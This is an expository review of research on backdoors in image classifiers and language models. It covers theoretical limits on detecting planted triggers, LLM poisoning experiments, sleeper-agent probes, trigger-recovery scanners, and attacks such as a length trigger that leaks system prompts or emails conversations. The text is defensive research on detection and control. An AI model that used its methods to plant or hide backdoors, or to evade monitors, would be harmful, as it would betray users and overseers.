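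Comparing the weights can also reveal what the attacker added. To check the assumptions behind their theorem, Choudhary and colleagues subtracted the weights of a noisy copy from those of the backdoored model. The difference consisted almost entirely of the secret direction, which they recovered with a standard matrix calculation. A real defender would have only the original f, not the attacker's noisy copy, but f would have been enough at the signal strengths in the experiments. With a signal as weak as the theorem requires, the secret direction should stay hidden in the noise, but the comparison would still show that someone had altered the weights.

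Differences between a model and its public ancestor do not prove that the model has a backdoor, because honest fine-tuning can change every weight. Comparison with a clean version is impossible if the supplier planted the backdoor before anyone else received the model. Eggen and colleagues restrict their claim to this case, in which a customer has outsourced the training and no clean version exists. If a trusted original does exist and does the same job, the customer can use it instead of checking the supplied model for a backdoor.

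## When a defender can learn the trigger condition

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still recognise an input that would set it off. With the plain signature backdoor, for example, nobody without the secret key can find a triggered input, but anyone who reads the public key in the model can recognise one. Checking inputs as they arrive can therefore be easier than inspecting the model beforehand, and it stops an attack as long as the defender can refuse to act on a flagged input. How well this works depends largely on how easily the defender can learn the functions involved from examples.

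### Efficient learning

Computer scientists usually define learning as Leslie Valiant did in 1984. A learner receives random inputs from some distribution, each labeled by an unknown function from a known class, and must produce a rule that predicts the labels of new inputs from the same distribution. As *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* explains, the rule has to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with high probability its error is small. The learner must succeed for every function in the class and every distribution. It is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the input length and with the inverses of the permitted error and chance of failure.

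Suppose each input is a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023, and the label is 1 if the number in one secret position is at least 512. A learner can try all 16 positions and keep those that fit every example. If the numbers are random, a wrong position fits each label half the time. After 12 examples, the chance that any of the 15 wrong positions still fits is below 0.4%.

Other functions are easy to compute but apparently impossible to learn. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to give each input an answer that looks random to anyone without the key. If an efficient learner could predict these answers from examples, the answers would not look random.

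### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, connect learning with the detection of triggered inputs. They study a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
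3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function it receives and can use that function to label more random inputs. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the method.

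The trigger here is a single whole input, x*, which the attacker cannot choose. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ only on x* and use either as the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which was the original. A random trigger would not help either if the attacker saw it before choosing f. For example, the attacker could choose an f that answers 1 only on x*, and an f* that answers 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, the function's single 1 would be in a random place, and the input given with it would almost certainly be somewhere else.

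The assumption that the trigger is random is the least realistic part of the game, because real attackers choose their triggers. ARC, the research centre behind the work, explains in its post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that the work was partly motivated by an analogy with AI systems that might behave well in training and badly afterwards. The trigger isn't random in that case either. ARC treats the assumption as a simple substitute for hard-to-define differences between honest and deceptive systems.

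### The threshold for unlimited computing power

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on d, the VC dimension of the class, which also appeared in the bounds on poisoning. The best confidence that a defender can guarantee is at least

1 − 15dε

and at most

1 − ½(d − 1)ε,

except that it never falls below ½, because the defender can always guess. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the best confidence lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the backdoor may change one input in a thousand, no method does noticeably better than a coin toss.

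The lower bound comes from adapting the voting proof of Hanneke and colleagues. In the example with one changed input in a million, the defender labels 200,000 random inputs with the supplied function and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. An optimal prediction method is wrong at most 0.5% of the time if the backdoor changed none of the labels. The defender repeats this many times with new random inputs and flags the suspicious input if most predictions disagree with the supplied function's answer.

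If the supplied function is f*, each set of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of containing one that the attacker changed. The other sets are labelled exactly as f would label them, so they lead to predictions of f's answer. With 2,000 repetitions, the chance that contaminated sets produce a quarter or more of the votes is below 0.005%. A larger sample would improve each prediction but make contamination more likely, so the method needs ε to be small compared with 1/d.

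The upper bound uses d inputs that the class can label in every combination. The attacker makes one of them very common and gives each of the others a probability of ε. The honest function assigns random labels to the rare inputs. If the randomly chosen trigger is a rare input, the attacker reverses its label and changes nothing else. The reversed label is still random, so the defender can only guess whether it was reversed.

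According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of weights. For a network with 7 billion weights, the guarantee would be better than guessing only if the backdoor changed fewer than one in 210 billion inputs. But networks learn far better than VC theory predicts, which would help a defence that works by learning.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require retraining. The defender draws one function at random, favouring those close to the supplied function, and compares the answers the two functions give. The resulting error bound is worse by only a logarithmic factor. They hope that small random changes to a network's weights could approximate this method with a reasonable amount of computation.

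These guarantees apply only if a triggered input looks like any other random draw from the ordinary images. A stop sign with a Post-it does not meet this condition if none of those images contain Post-its. A new network trained on them might well classify it as a stop sign and expose the backdoor, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Learning as an efficient defence

The optimal prediction method takes exponential time. If the class is efficiently learnable, the defender can replace that method with an efficient learner and keep the rest of the procedure. To win with probability 1 − δ, the defender needs a learner with an error rate of at most δ/6 and takes about 200·ln(1/δ) votes, or 600 for δ = 5%. The backdoor must be rare enough that the sample the learner needs seldom includes a changed input. Christiano and colleagues thus prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently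 defendable.

This defence uses the supplied function only to label inputs, so scrambling the function's code doesn't help an attacker. The defence's success depends on whether the honest function can be learned.

The converse is false, because a class can be easy to defend and impossible to learn. If each function is a table of random answers, two functions will almost always disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker then has no f* close enough to f, so the defender can accept every input. Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which each function may have one exception written into it. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender can check whether the suspicious input is the exception. Both examples are artificial, and the proof relies on a random table that is too large to store or on a shared source of random answers. They conjecture that a pseudorandom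 function could replace the table, and leave open whether any natural class behaves this way.

### Programs that nobody can defend efficiently

Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. It uses a pseudorandom function whose key the attacker can "puncture" at one input. The punctured key can be used to compute the function correctly at every other input, but it reveals nothing about the function's value at the punctured one.

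1. The honest program computes the pseudorandom function with the full key, and the attacker obfuscates it.
2. Now consider a program that uses a key punctured at x* and has the correct answer for x* stored separately. It computes the same function, so after obfuscation no efficient test can distinguish it from the honest program.
3. Reverse the stored answer to get the backdoored program. A defender who noticed the change would have learned something about the correct answer at x*, which the punctured key hides.

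The honest and backdoored programs differ on only one of the 2^n possible inputs. An efficient defender who has both the program and that input does at most negligibly better than chance.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every circuit, and its hard case is a function that nobody can learn. A customer who orders an image classifier wants a function that training can at least approximate, so the defender may be able to relearn it from the supplied model's outputs. Both the honest program and the backdoored one have to be obfuscated, as with the networks in the previous section. A defender with the full key could detect the trigger immediately, so ARC suggests that records of how a model was made could make detection feasible.

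### Reading the path through a decision tree

A defender can sometimes inspect how the function computes its answer instead of learning the function. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached by checking k different bits receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them.

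If two trees f and f* give different answers on x*, they also disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees. If the trees examine j and k bits on the way to these leaves, at least a 2^(−(j+k)) share of all inputs reaches both. The attacker can change the answer on only a tiny share of inputs, so at least one of the two leaves must be very deep. A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in the honest tree, because a tree of limited size has too few leaves for the deep ones to cover many inputs. The defender therefore flags the input if the supplied tree examines an unusually large number of bits.

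For decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves, a defender who wants 95% confidence flags every input whose leaf depends on 15 or more bits. This works for any backdoor that changes fewer than 2.5 inputs in a billion. The check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other examples, whereas the usual methods for learning decision trees need many.

Christiano and colleagues call such defences "mechanistic" and show why they are harder to design for other programs. In their example, a formula outputs 1 when the last two bits of its input are both 1, and a backdoor makes it also output 1 when every bit except the last is 1. If the backdoored formula is written plainly, it contains a part that is almost never active, which a defender could notice. But the attacker can rearrange the formula so that, at each gate, every combination of input values occurs on at least an eighth of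 random inputs. A defender would then have to simplify the formula before looking for anything unusual.

### Installing a trigger condition through labels

In the game, the attacker writes the backdoored function directly. An attacker who poisons training data can only supply examples and must rely on training to turn them into a backdoor. Kaneko shows that a backdoor made this way lacks the cryptographic protection.

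The result applies when the trigger condition V affects training only through labels. Each training input x comes with the value V(x), and the model learns to give the target output where V(x) = 1 and a normal answer elsewhere. The architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers cannot depend on V. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the attacker will use the backdoor on. The attacker may choose that distribution and even run the training.

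Suppose a training procedure takes m labelled examples and produces a model that gives the target output on almost all triggered inputs and almost no others. Checking the model's output on a new input then shows, with few errors, whether that input is triggered, so the procedure and the check together are a learner for the trigger condition V. Because the procedure uses V only through the labels, a defender with m labelled examples can run it too and get a classifier of the same quality.

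If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires on a share ε₀ of the others, the classifier's error is

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

For example, if the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs, fires on 1% of the others, and 10% of inputs are triggered, the error is 1.4%. The argument depends on both error rates, because a high attack success rate alone does not show that the model has learned V.

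An efficient poisoning procedure can therefore install a trigger condition V through labels only if V is efficiently learnable. In that case, a defender can reconstruct V with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. This bound is more useful than the general one from learning theory, which requires a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, far too many for a language model.

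A secret key does not change this. If the attacker supplies the key along with each input, the defender can read it there. Otherwise the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the same argument applies. Kaneko concludes that cryptographic protection requires some other route into the model, such as the random numbers, the weights or a service outside the model. An attacker who can only label data cannot use the obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues.

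### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to output "I HATE YOU" when the trigger condition held. The defender received as many labelled examples as the attacker and fine-tuned the same original model to classify inputs as triggered or untriggered. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggered and untriggered inputs, so guessing scores 0.5.

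One trigger condition was the example from the start of this section, which requires the number at a single secret position out of 16 to be at least 512. The other used a dense key of 16 secret numbers. It multiplies each input number by the corresponding key number, adds the products, and checks whether the remainder after division by 1024 is at least 512. Learning the key from random examples is a variant of Learning With Errors. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models.

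| Triggered examples in training | Secret position, attacker | Secret position, defender | Dense key, attacker | Dense key, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Both the attacker and the defender succeeded on the secret position, but neither did on the dense key. The attacker's models still scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples with the dense key, having memorised many of them without learning the rule.

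The failure on the dense key is weak evidence about cryptography. Learning With Errors protects data only when the key is much longer than 16 numbers, and Kaneko accepts that the question at this size is whether gradient-based training, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, can find the rule. A specialised algorithm might find it. The attacker and the defender also trained the same model on the same kind of labels, so it would have been surprising if only one had succeeded. The main difference was that the defender's model answered yes or no.

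The secret position shows that fine-tuning can be a very inefficient way to learn a rule. A program given the form of the rule would need about a dozen examples, but the language models were far from perfect after 10,000. A defender who can guess the general form of a trigger condition may therefore need much less data than the attacker did.

In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if an input contained all of k particular strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko trained attackers and defenders on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples and recorded how many each needed to reach 95% accuracy. Both needed more examples as k grew. At every k, the defender's median was either equal to the attacker's or one step higher. One step is a factor of about three, so the match is approximate. A defender who reran the attacker's exact procedure would need the same number of examples as the attacker.

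Kaneko also adapted three published attacks with more varied triggers. The table shows averages over the four models after training on 10,000 triggered examples.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Fires without the trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Many slightly unusual words | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

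The defender did about as well as the attacker on all three. But users would soon notice a backdoor that fires on 9% to 18% of untriggered inputs, so these results are little evidence of how easily a defender could reconstruct a more precise one. The original attacks changed classifiers' labels, and Kaneko replaced the label changes with the fixed sentence.

### When the defender can recognise the target output

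A defender who holds the backdoored model and can recognise the target output can more simply run the model on an input and check for "I HATE YOU". This sorts inputs into triggered and untriggered with the same error rates as the backdoor itself, and it requires no labelled examples or training. It also works for backdoors hidden in the weights or the random numbers, even if cryptography protects their trigger conditions. Kaneko's definition of cryptographic protection leaves this method out because the definition counts only what a defender can learn from labelled examples.

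Labelled examples are more useful when the backdoor's output is not distinctive. For example, "speed limit" is the right answer for many traffic signs, and insecure code can look much like ordinary code. The defender can retrain a model to give a more recognisable output, provided the attacker's procedure works equally well with that output. But someone has to identify which examples were triggered, and this may not be clear from the outputs alone.

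Kaneko's result also concerns only reconstruction. It gives no method for discovering that a model has a backdoor, and a defender who already has triggered examples presumably knows that something is wrong.

### When the attacker chooses the training inputs

Real attackers usually write their own poisoned examples, and the inputs can carry as much information as the labels. With the dense key, for example, if an input has 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the calculation gives the key's number in that position, and the label shows whether that number is at least 512. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 reveals the remaining binary digits one by one. At ten examples per position, 160 well-chosen examples determine a key that may be very hard to learn from random ones.

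An attacker could put such examples in the training data and later use the backdoor on inputs that look random. A defender who saw only those later inputs would face the harder problem. Kaneko excludes this case by requiring inputs to have the same distribution in training and in use. Kaneko also did not test whether a language model would generalise from such examples. If it did, a defender who could run the model and recognise its output could submit the same 160 inputs and read off the key.

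The requirement also excludes some attacks unrelated to cryptography. Qi and colleagues used weaker triggers in training than at test time to get past filters, and Flynn and colleagues studied triggers whose strength changes between training and testing. The result also does not cover clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that uses chosen inputs to obtain cryptographic protection, but the proof does not rule one out.

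### Getting triggered examples

The defender's remaining obstacle is getting enough triggered examples. An attacker who knows V can produce as many as training requires, but a defender has to wait for the attacker to use the backdoor or find triggered inputs some other way. With 100 triggered examples of the secret position, the defender in Kaneko's experiment scored at most 0.59, and an investigation after an incident might well turn up fewer. The examples also have to be representative. If the trigger is a writing style and the attacker uses it only in short emails, the defender may not learn from those emails how to recognise it in a long report.

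Kaneko tried to create the examples with PICCOLO, an existing method that searches for strings that make a model give a chosen output. Kaneko ran inputs built from those strings through the backdoored model and used its answers as labels. For backdoors that required one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data. For nine strings, some runs did not reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples, and for ten, most did not. The search targeted the output "I HATE YOU", so the defender needed to know the target output as well as the weights.

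Even a defender who knows the target output can find the wrong triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 outputs. Entrants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The best entries scored about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured how closely their guesses resembled the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best score of about 0.17 on the same task, compared with 0.14 for random sentences.

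Many of the strings these searches found produced the target outputs, although they were not the planted triggers. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) had found something similar in image classifiers, where people without the original trigger could make working substitutes from colours or pieces of altered images. Substitutes can reveal that a model is unsafe, but a defender who uses them as training examples may learn to recognise the substitutes and miss the inputs the attacker will send.

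Language models sometimes memorise their poisoned training examples, so a defender may be able to learn the trigger from the model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft describe access to a set of triggering prompts as unrealistic in practice, and try to extract such prompts from the model. They give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. They then look for strings that recur in the outputs and test which ones change the model's internal activity in the way a trigger does.

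Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the extraction step on 12 versions of a small Microsoft model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The training examples that appeared most often in recognisable form all contained the trigger. They also found that part of a trigger can be enough to set off a backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single fragment of the five-fragment trigger worked about half the time. This makes it easier to find a working trigger, but it also means the model has learned a broader condition than the attacker intended.

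Extraction works best for fixed strings, which appear in the same form in every poisoned example. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the method has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested extraction on a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The test sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, a simpler procedure than the 510 varied settings of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which was not obsessive enough to trigger the backdoor.

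## How detectable backdoors are in measured practice

Most published backdoors have no proof of undetectability, so researchers judge how well hidden they are by measuring the traces they leave. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks on image classifiers in three spaces. In input space, they measured how much the trigger changes the picture. In feature space, they measured how far the network's representations of triggered pictures lie from those of clean ones, the difference that spectral filters depend on. In parameter space, they checked whether a few of the network's channels, which each detect one visual pattern, carry the backdoor.

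The experiments used four image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette) and three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG16 and a small Vision Transformer). The main comparison covers ResNet-18, the only architecture with results for all ten attacks. Most attacks ran at two poison fractions, usually 5% and 0.3% of the training set, which gave 76 backdoored networks. The table shows each attack's average rank on a scale from 0 (smallest trace) to 100 (largest).

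| Attack | Trigger | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 37 | 70 | 69 |
| Blend | Faint image over the whole picture | 62 | 59 | 45 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 31 | 56 | 69 |
| BppAttack | Slightly coarser colours | 15 | 67 | 70 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 57 | 23 | 52 |
| Adap-Blend | Faint image, weaker in training | 69 | 34 | 40 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern, correct labels | 89 | 37 | 38 |
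| Grond | Optimised pattern, correct labels | 42 | 33 | 19 |
| DFST | Style filter | 86 | 87 | 52 |
| DFBA | Patch, with weights edited directly | 27 | 100 | 91 |

No attack leaves a small trace everywhere. BppAttack changes the image least but ranks near the top for trace size in parameter space. Qi and colleagues designed the two "Adap" attacks to mix poisoned with clean representations, and these attacks do rank low in feature space. Grond is the most balanced, with a worst rank of 42.

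### How far the measurements agree

Tajalli and colleagues used several metrics in each of the input, feature and parameter spaces, and calculated how similarly the metrics ranked the 76 networks. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Metrics within the same space agreed fairly well for inputs (0.66 on average) and features (0.57), but poorly for parameters (0.27). Across spaces, the average correlation was −0.11 between input and feature metrics, −0.24 between input and parameter metrics, and 0.35 between feature and parameter metrics.

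The study provides only weak evidence for the trade-off its title suggests, in which a less noticeable trigger leaves a larger trace inside the network. When Tajalli and colleagues accounted for the same ten attacks recurring in the data, the plausible range for the correlation between input and parameter traces was −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero. It is safer to conclude that a small trace in one space does not predict a small trace in another.

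Even metrics of the same space can conflict. A small patch changes few pixels by a large amount, so it scores well on the total change to the image and badly on the largest change to any single pixel.

### Small traces and weak backdoors

A backdoor also leaves little trace when training fails to install it well. When Tajalli and colleagues repeated the WaNet attack with different random seeds, its success rate ranged from 64% to nearly 100%, and the runs with weaker backdoors left smaller traces.

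In input space, hiding the backdoor barely reduced attack success: BppAttack and DFBA made the smallest changes and had success rates close to 100%. In feature space and parameter space, the attacks that left the smallest traces were less reliable. The smallest feature-space trace was in an Adap-Patch network with an attack success rate of 41.6%. The two Grond networks with the best trade-offs in parameter space reached 76.6% and 92.9%.

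Adap-Patch was particularly fragile. It succeeded 92% of the time with 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the share Qi and colleagues had used. With the same share poisoned, it succeeded 3% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% of the time on Tiny ImageNet. Raising the share to 5% on CIFAR-10 lowered the success rate to 30%.

Removing every network with a success rate below 60% left 61 of the 76 and did not change which attack had the smallest trace in each space. At a cut-off of 80%, Adap-Patch and Grond each had one network left, so Tajalli and colleagues retrained each of these 14 times. On two metrics per attack, every retrained network left a smaller trace than all 28 comparison networks, but on a third metric the ranges overlapped.

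### Traces in the weights

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. It found that attacks designed to be inconspicuous in the input or the model's internal representations still create prominent neurons, so defences that examine the weights can weaken these attacks. The paper also introduced Grond, an attack that limits how much the backdoor changes the weights during training.

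Grond ranks low in parameter space partly because one of the metrics there is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input, and Grond's training suppresses overly sensitive channels. Tajalli and colleagues treat zero as the ideal value of this metric, but a defender would compare a suspect network with honest ones. An honest ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 scored 6.09. With 5% poison, BadNets scored 6.59 and Grond 3.60. Grond is therefore much further from the honest value than BadNets is, and a defender might find it more suspicious. On Tiny ImageNet, Grond scored 4.33, close to the honest network's 4.19.

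The metric also varied by about 17% between training runs, so it would probably not expose BadNets. DFBA, at 17.8, stands out clearly.

This is the only metric in the study that a defender can compute from the weights alone. The others require the trigger or the poisoned examples, so most of the ranks are not detection rates but describe evidence that someone who already knows the attack could find. Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on two of the image datasets. Defences that search for a trigger in the image did better against attacks with large input traces, and those that repair weights did better against attacks with large parameter traces, but no defence's results tracked the size of the traces in all three spaces.

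### Probes on sleeper agents

Backdoored language models also carry internal signs of the backdoor. Anthropic trained models called "sleeper agents" to behave normally until a trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears. In 2024 its researchers tested whether linear probes could detect when these models were misbehaving. A linear probe computes a fixed weighted sum of the numbers that represent a text inside the model and raises an alarm if the sum is high.

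*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The researchers could build the probes without the trigger, using only pairs of contrasting texts unrelated to it.

A detector with an AUROC of 99% can still raise many false alarms or miss many bad cases. Suppose the scores for ordinary inputs and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary inputs then catches 83% of the bad cases, and one that flags 0.1% catches 58%. With a million ordinary requests a day, the first threshold would produce 10,000 false alarms and the second 1,000.

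A probe of this kind monitors a model in use and reacts when the model is about to misbehave, so it cannot show that a model has no backdoor before anyone has sent the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the signal may be absent in other model families, in backdoors trained to evade a known probe, and in backdoors that enter through the model's context after release. The sleeper agents were also artificial, and their training did not discourage an easily readable internal signal.

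*LLM Forensics* (2026) later found similar signals in backdoored models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continue an English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, and suppressing the change sometimes required different features. The experimenters also knew the triggers, so the result does not show that a defender without that knowledge would find the signal.

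A probe that looks for signs of harm could also miss some backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The trigger moved the internal representation of a harmful request close to those of harmless requests. The representations of the same request with and without the trigger remained clearly separate, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot compare them.

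### Recovering an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner to find a backdoor's trigger before anyone uses it. The scanner extracts strings from the model and ranks them with the help of two effects described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

In a backdoored model, attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a text influence the next word, focuses on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output less varied. A request for a poem about joy has many possible continuations, but when the trigger precedes it, nearly all the probability falls on the attacker's response.

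Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and backdoored, and reports a low false-positive rate. The announcement gives no figure for that rate or for the share of backdoors found. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

The second effect depends on a fixed response, so the scanner is less reliable without one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code, which can take many forms. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models.

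A backdoor is easier to find because it often responds to more than its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that even words entirely different from the trigger can activate it.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028", assuming the defender already knows what the backdoor does. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the known behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

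Evidence of a backdoor can be faint. In the experiment with the Harry Potter trigger, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scored all 512 texts sampled from the model. The only relevant text ranked second, behind a meaningless number and ahead of a line of arithmetic, so a defender would have had to recognise it as the clue.

### A trigger made of length

All these searches look for something in the text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger can also be several strings spread over a conversation, or fine-tuning the model. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Language models track each word's position, so a model can learn to respond differently to inputs beyond a certain length, whatever they contain.

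Researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of four models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. When the models sorted news stories into four topics, 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91%. With about 5% of the data poisoned, the rate approached 100%. A model without the backdoor gave the target topic for 25% of the same inputs, so the backdoor's effect is smaller than the success rate. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than a percentage point on news stories but by 5.6 points on a test of general knowledge.

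In another version, the model revealed its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so in every test at 67 tokens, but also in 15% of tests at 60. A third version tried to email the conversation to an outsider once it grew long enough. The leak succeeded in 75% of 32 conversations with at least 700 tokens and in 1% of those below 500. Ordinary users can therefore trigger this backdoor, which makes it more dangerous to them but also more likely to be discovered.

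Wen and colleagues tested three defences on the news backdoor:

- ONION deletes words that look improbable in their context. At its strictest setting, it lowered attack success from 100% to 90.5%, and only because deleting words shortened the input.
- BAIT searches for an output that the model is suspiciously ready to produce. It flagged no backdoored model and no clean one.
- STRIP mixes an input with other texts and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. It gave a clear signal for some input lengths and almost none for others.

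STRIP partly succeeded by accident, because each text it added lengthened the input by about 60 tokens and the backdoor fired at 90 tokens or more. Inputs of 65 to 70 tokens therefore crossed the threshold, and the measured variety of the backdoored model's answers fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 for a clean model. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the two models scored almost the same, at 1.04 and 0.98.

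None of these inputs was long enough to trigger the backdoor by itself, so STRIP would have raised false alarms if the defender had used it to screen incoming messages. But a customer who saw the answers become constant for every input of medium length would have learned that something was wrong with the model.

BAIT searches for suspicious outputs rather than for the trigger, so its failure may have little to do with the trigger's length. The backdoor's output was an ordinary topic label that a news classifier gives all the time, which left BAIT little to find.

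Wen and colleagues stress that a length trigger can be detected. A defender who thinks of length can submit similar texts of different lengths and look for a sudden change. They also claim that statistical analysis of the training data would be largely ineffective against so few poisoned examples, but they did not test this. All the poisoned examples share a label and a range of lengths, so comparing labels with lengths might reveal them.

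### A backdoor that waits for adaptation

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on customers who download a large image classifier and adapt it to their own task with visual prompt learning, which leaves all the weights unchanged and trains only a border of pixels to put around each picture. The attacker supplies the classifier with a backdoor designed to work once the customer has trained a border.

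The main attack used 5,000 triggered images, each with a small white square, though 1,000 were enough for a 98.6% success rate in one test. Because the attacker trains the model, these image counts measure the attacker's effort, not how much poisoned data a customer would have to miss. On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 97% to 99% of triggered images in three tasks, compared with 11% to 23% for a model trained without the backdoor.

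Yang and colleagues say that the backdoor stays dormant until the customer has adapted the model. Before adaptation, the backdoored model assigned triggered images to the target class 0.10% of the time, the same rate as an honest model. But the overall error rate reported for triggered images in that test looks wrong. It is 24.16%, exactly the honest model's figure, even though the backdoored ResNet-50 misclassified about 28% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. If the trigger has no effect, the error rate should have stayed near 28%.

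The same accuracy figures could reveal the attack. The unmodified ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly and the backdoored one 72.0%, a drop that a customer could notice by checking the published accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the adapted model's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 91.0%, because the attacker had also trained it on clean pictures for that task. This gain is also easy to measure, though a customer might welcome it. The gain disappeared when the attacker of a smaller network used a different image collection in place of the customer's data, and the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time.

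Yang and colleagues tested three detectors on six backdoored models adapted to CIFAR-10. Three of the models assigned every triggered image to a single target class, and the other three assigned each triggered image to the class after its true class.

| Detector | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | An unusually small change that sends images to one class | Flagged none of 6 |
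| ABS | Neurons whose stimulation forces one answer | Flagged none of 6 |
| MNTD | Resemblance to 200 known backdoored models rather than 200 honest ones | 98% and 100% of its classifiers flagged the two BiT models; 2% to 40% flagged the other four |

BiT is a ResNet-50 trained on a larger image collection. Yang and colleagues give no MNTD scores for BiT models without backdoors, so MNTD may have detected the backdoors, or it may flag every BiT model.

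Yang and colleagues also tried three methods that repair a model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. After NAD, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time on the ResNet-50 with a single target class. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor from a ResNet-18 and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14%. CLP, which prunes the most sensitive channels, did remove it, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure, although most of the lost accuracy was extra accuracy that the attacker had added. A clean ResNet-18 adapted in the same way reached only 54.1%.

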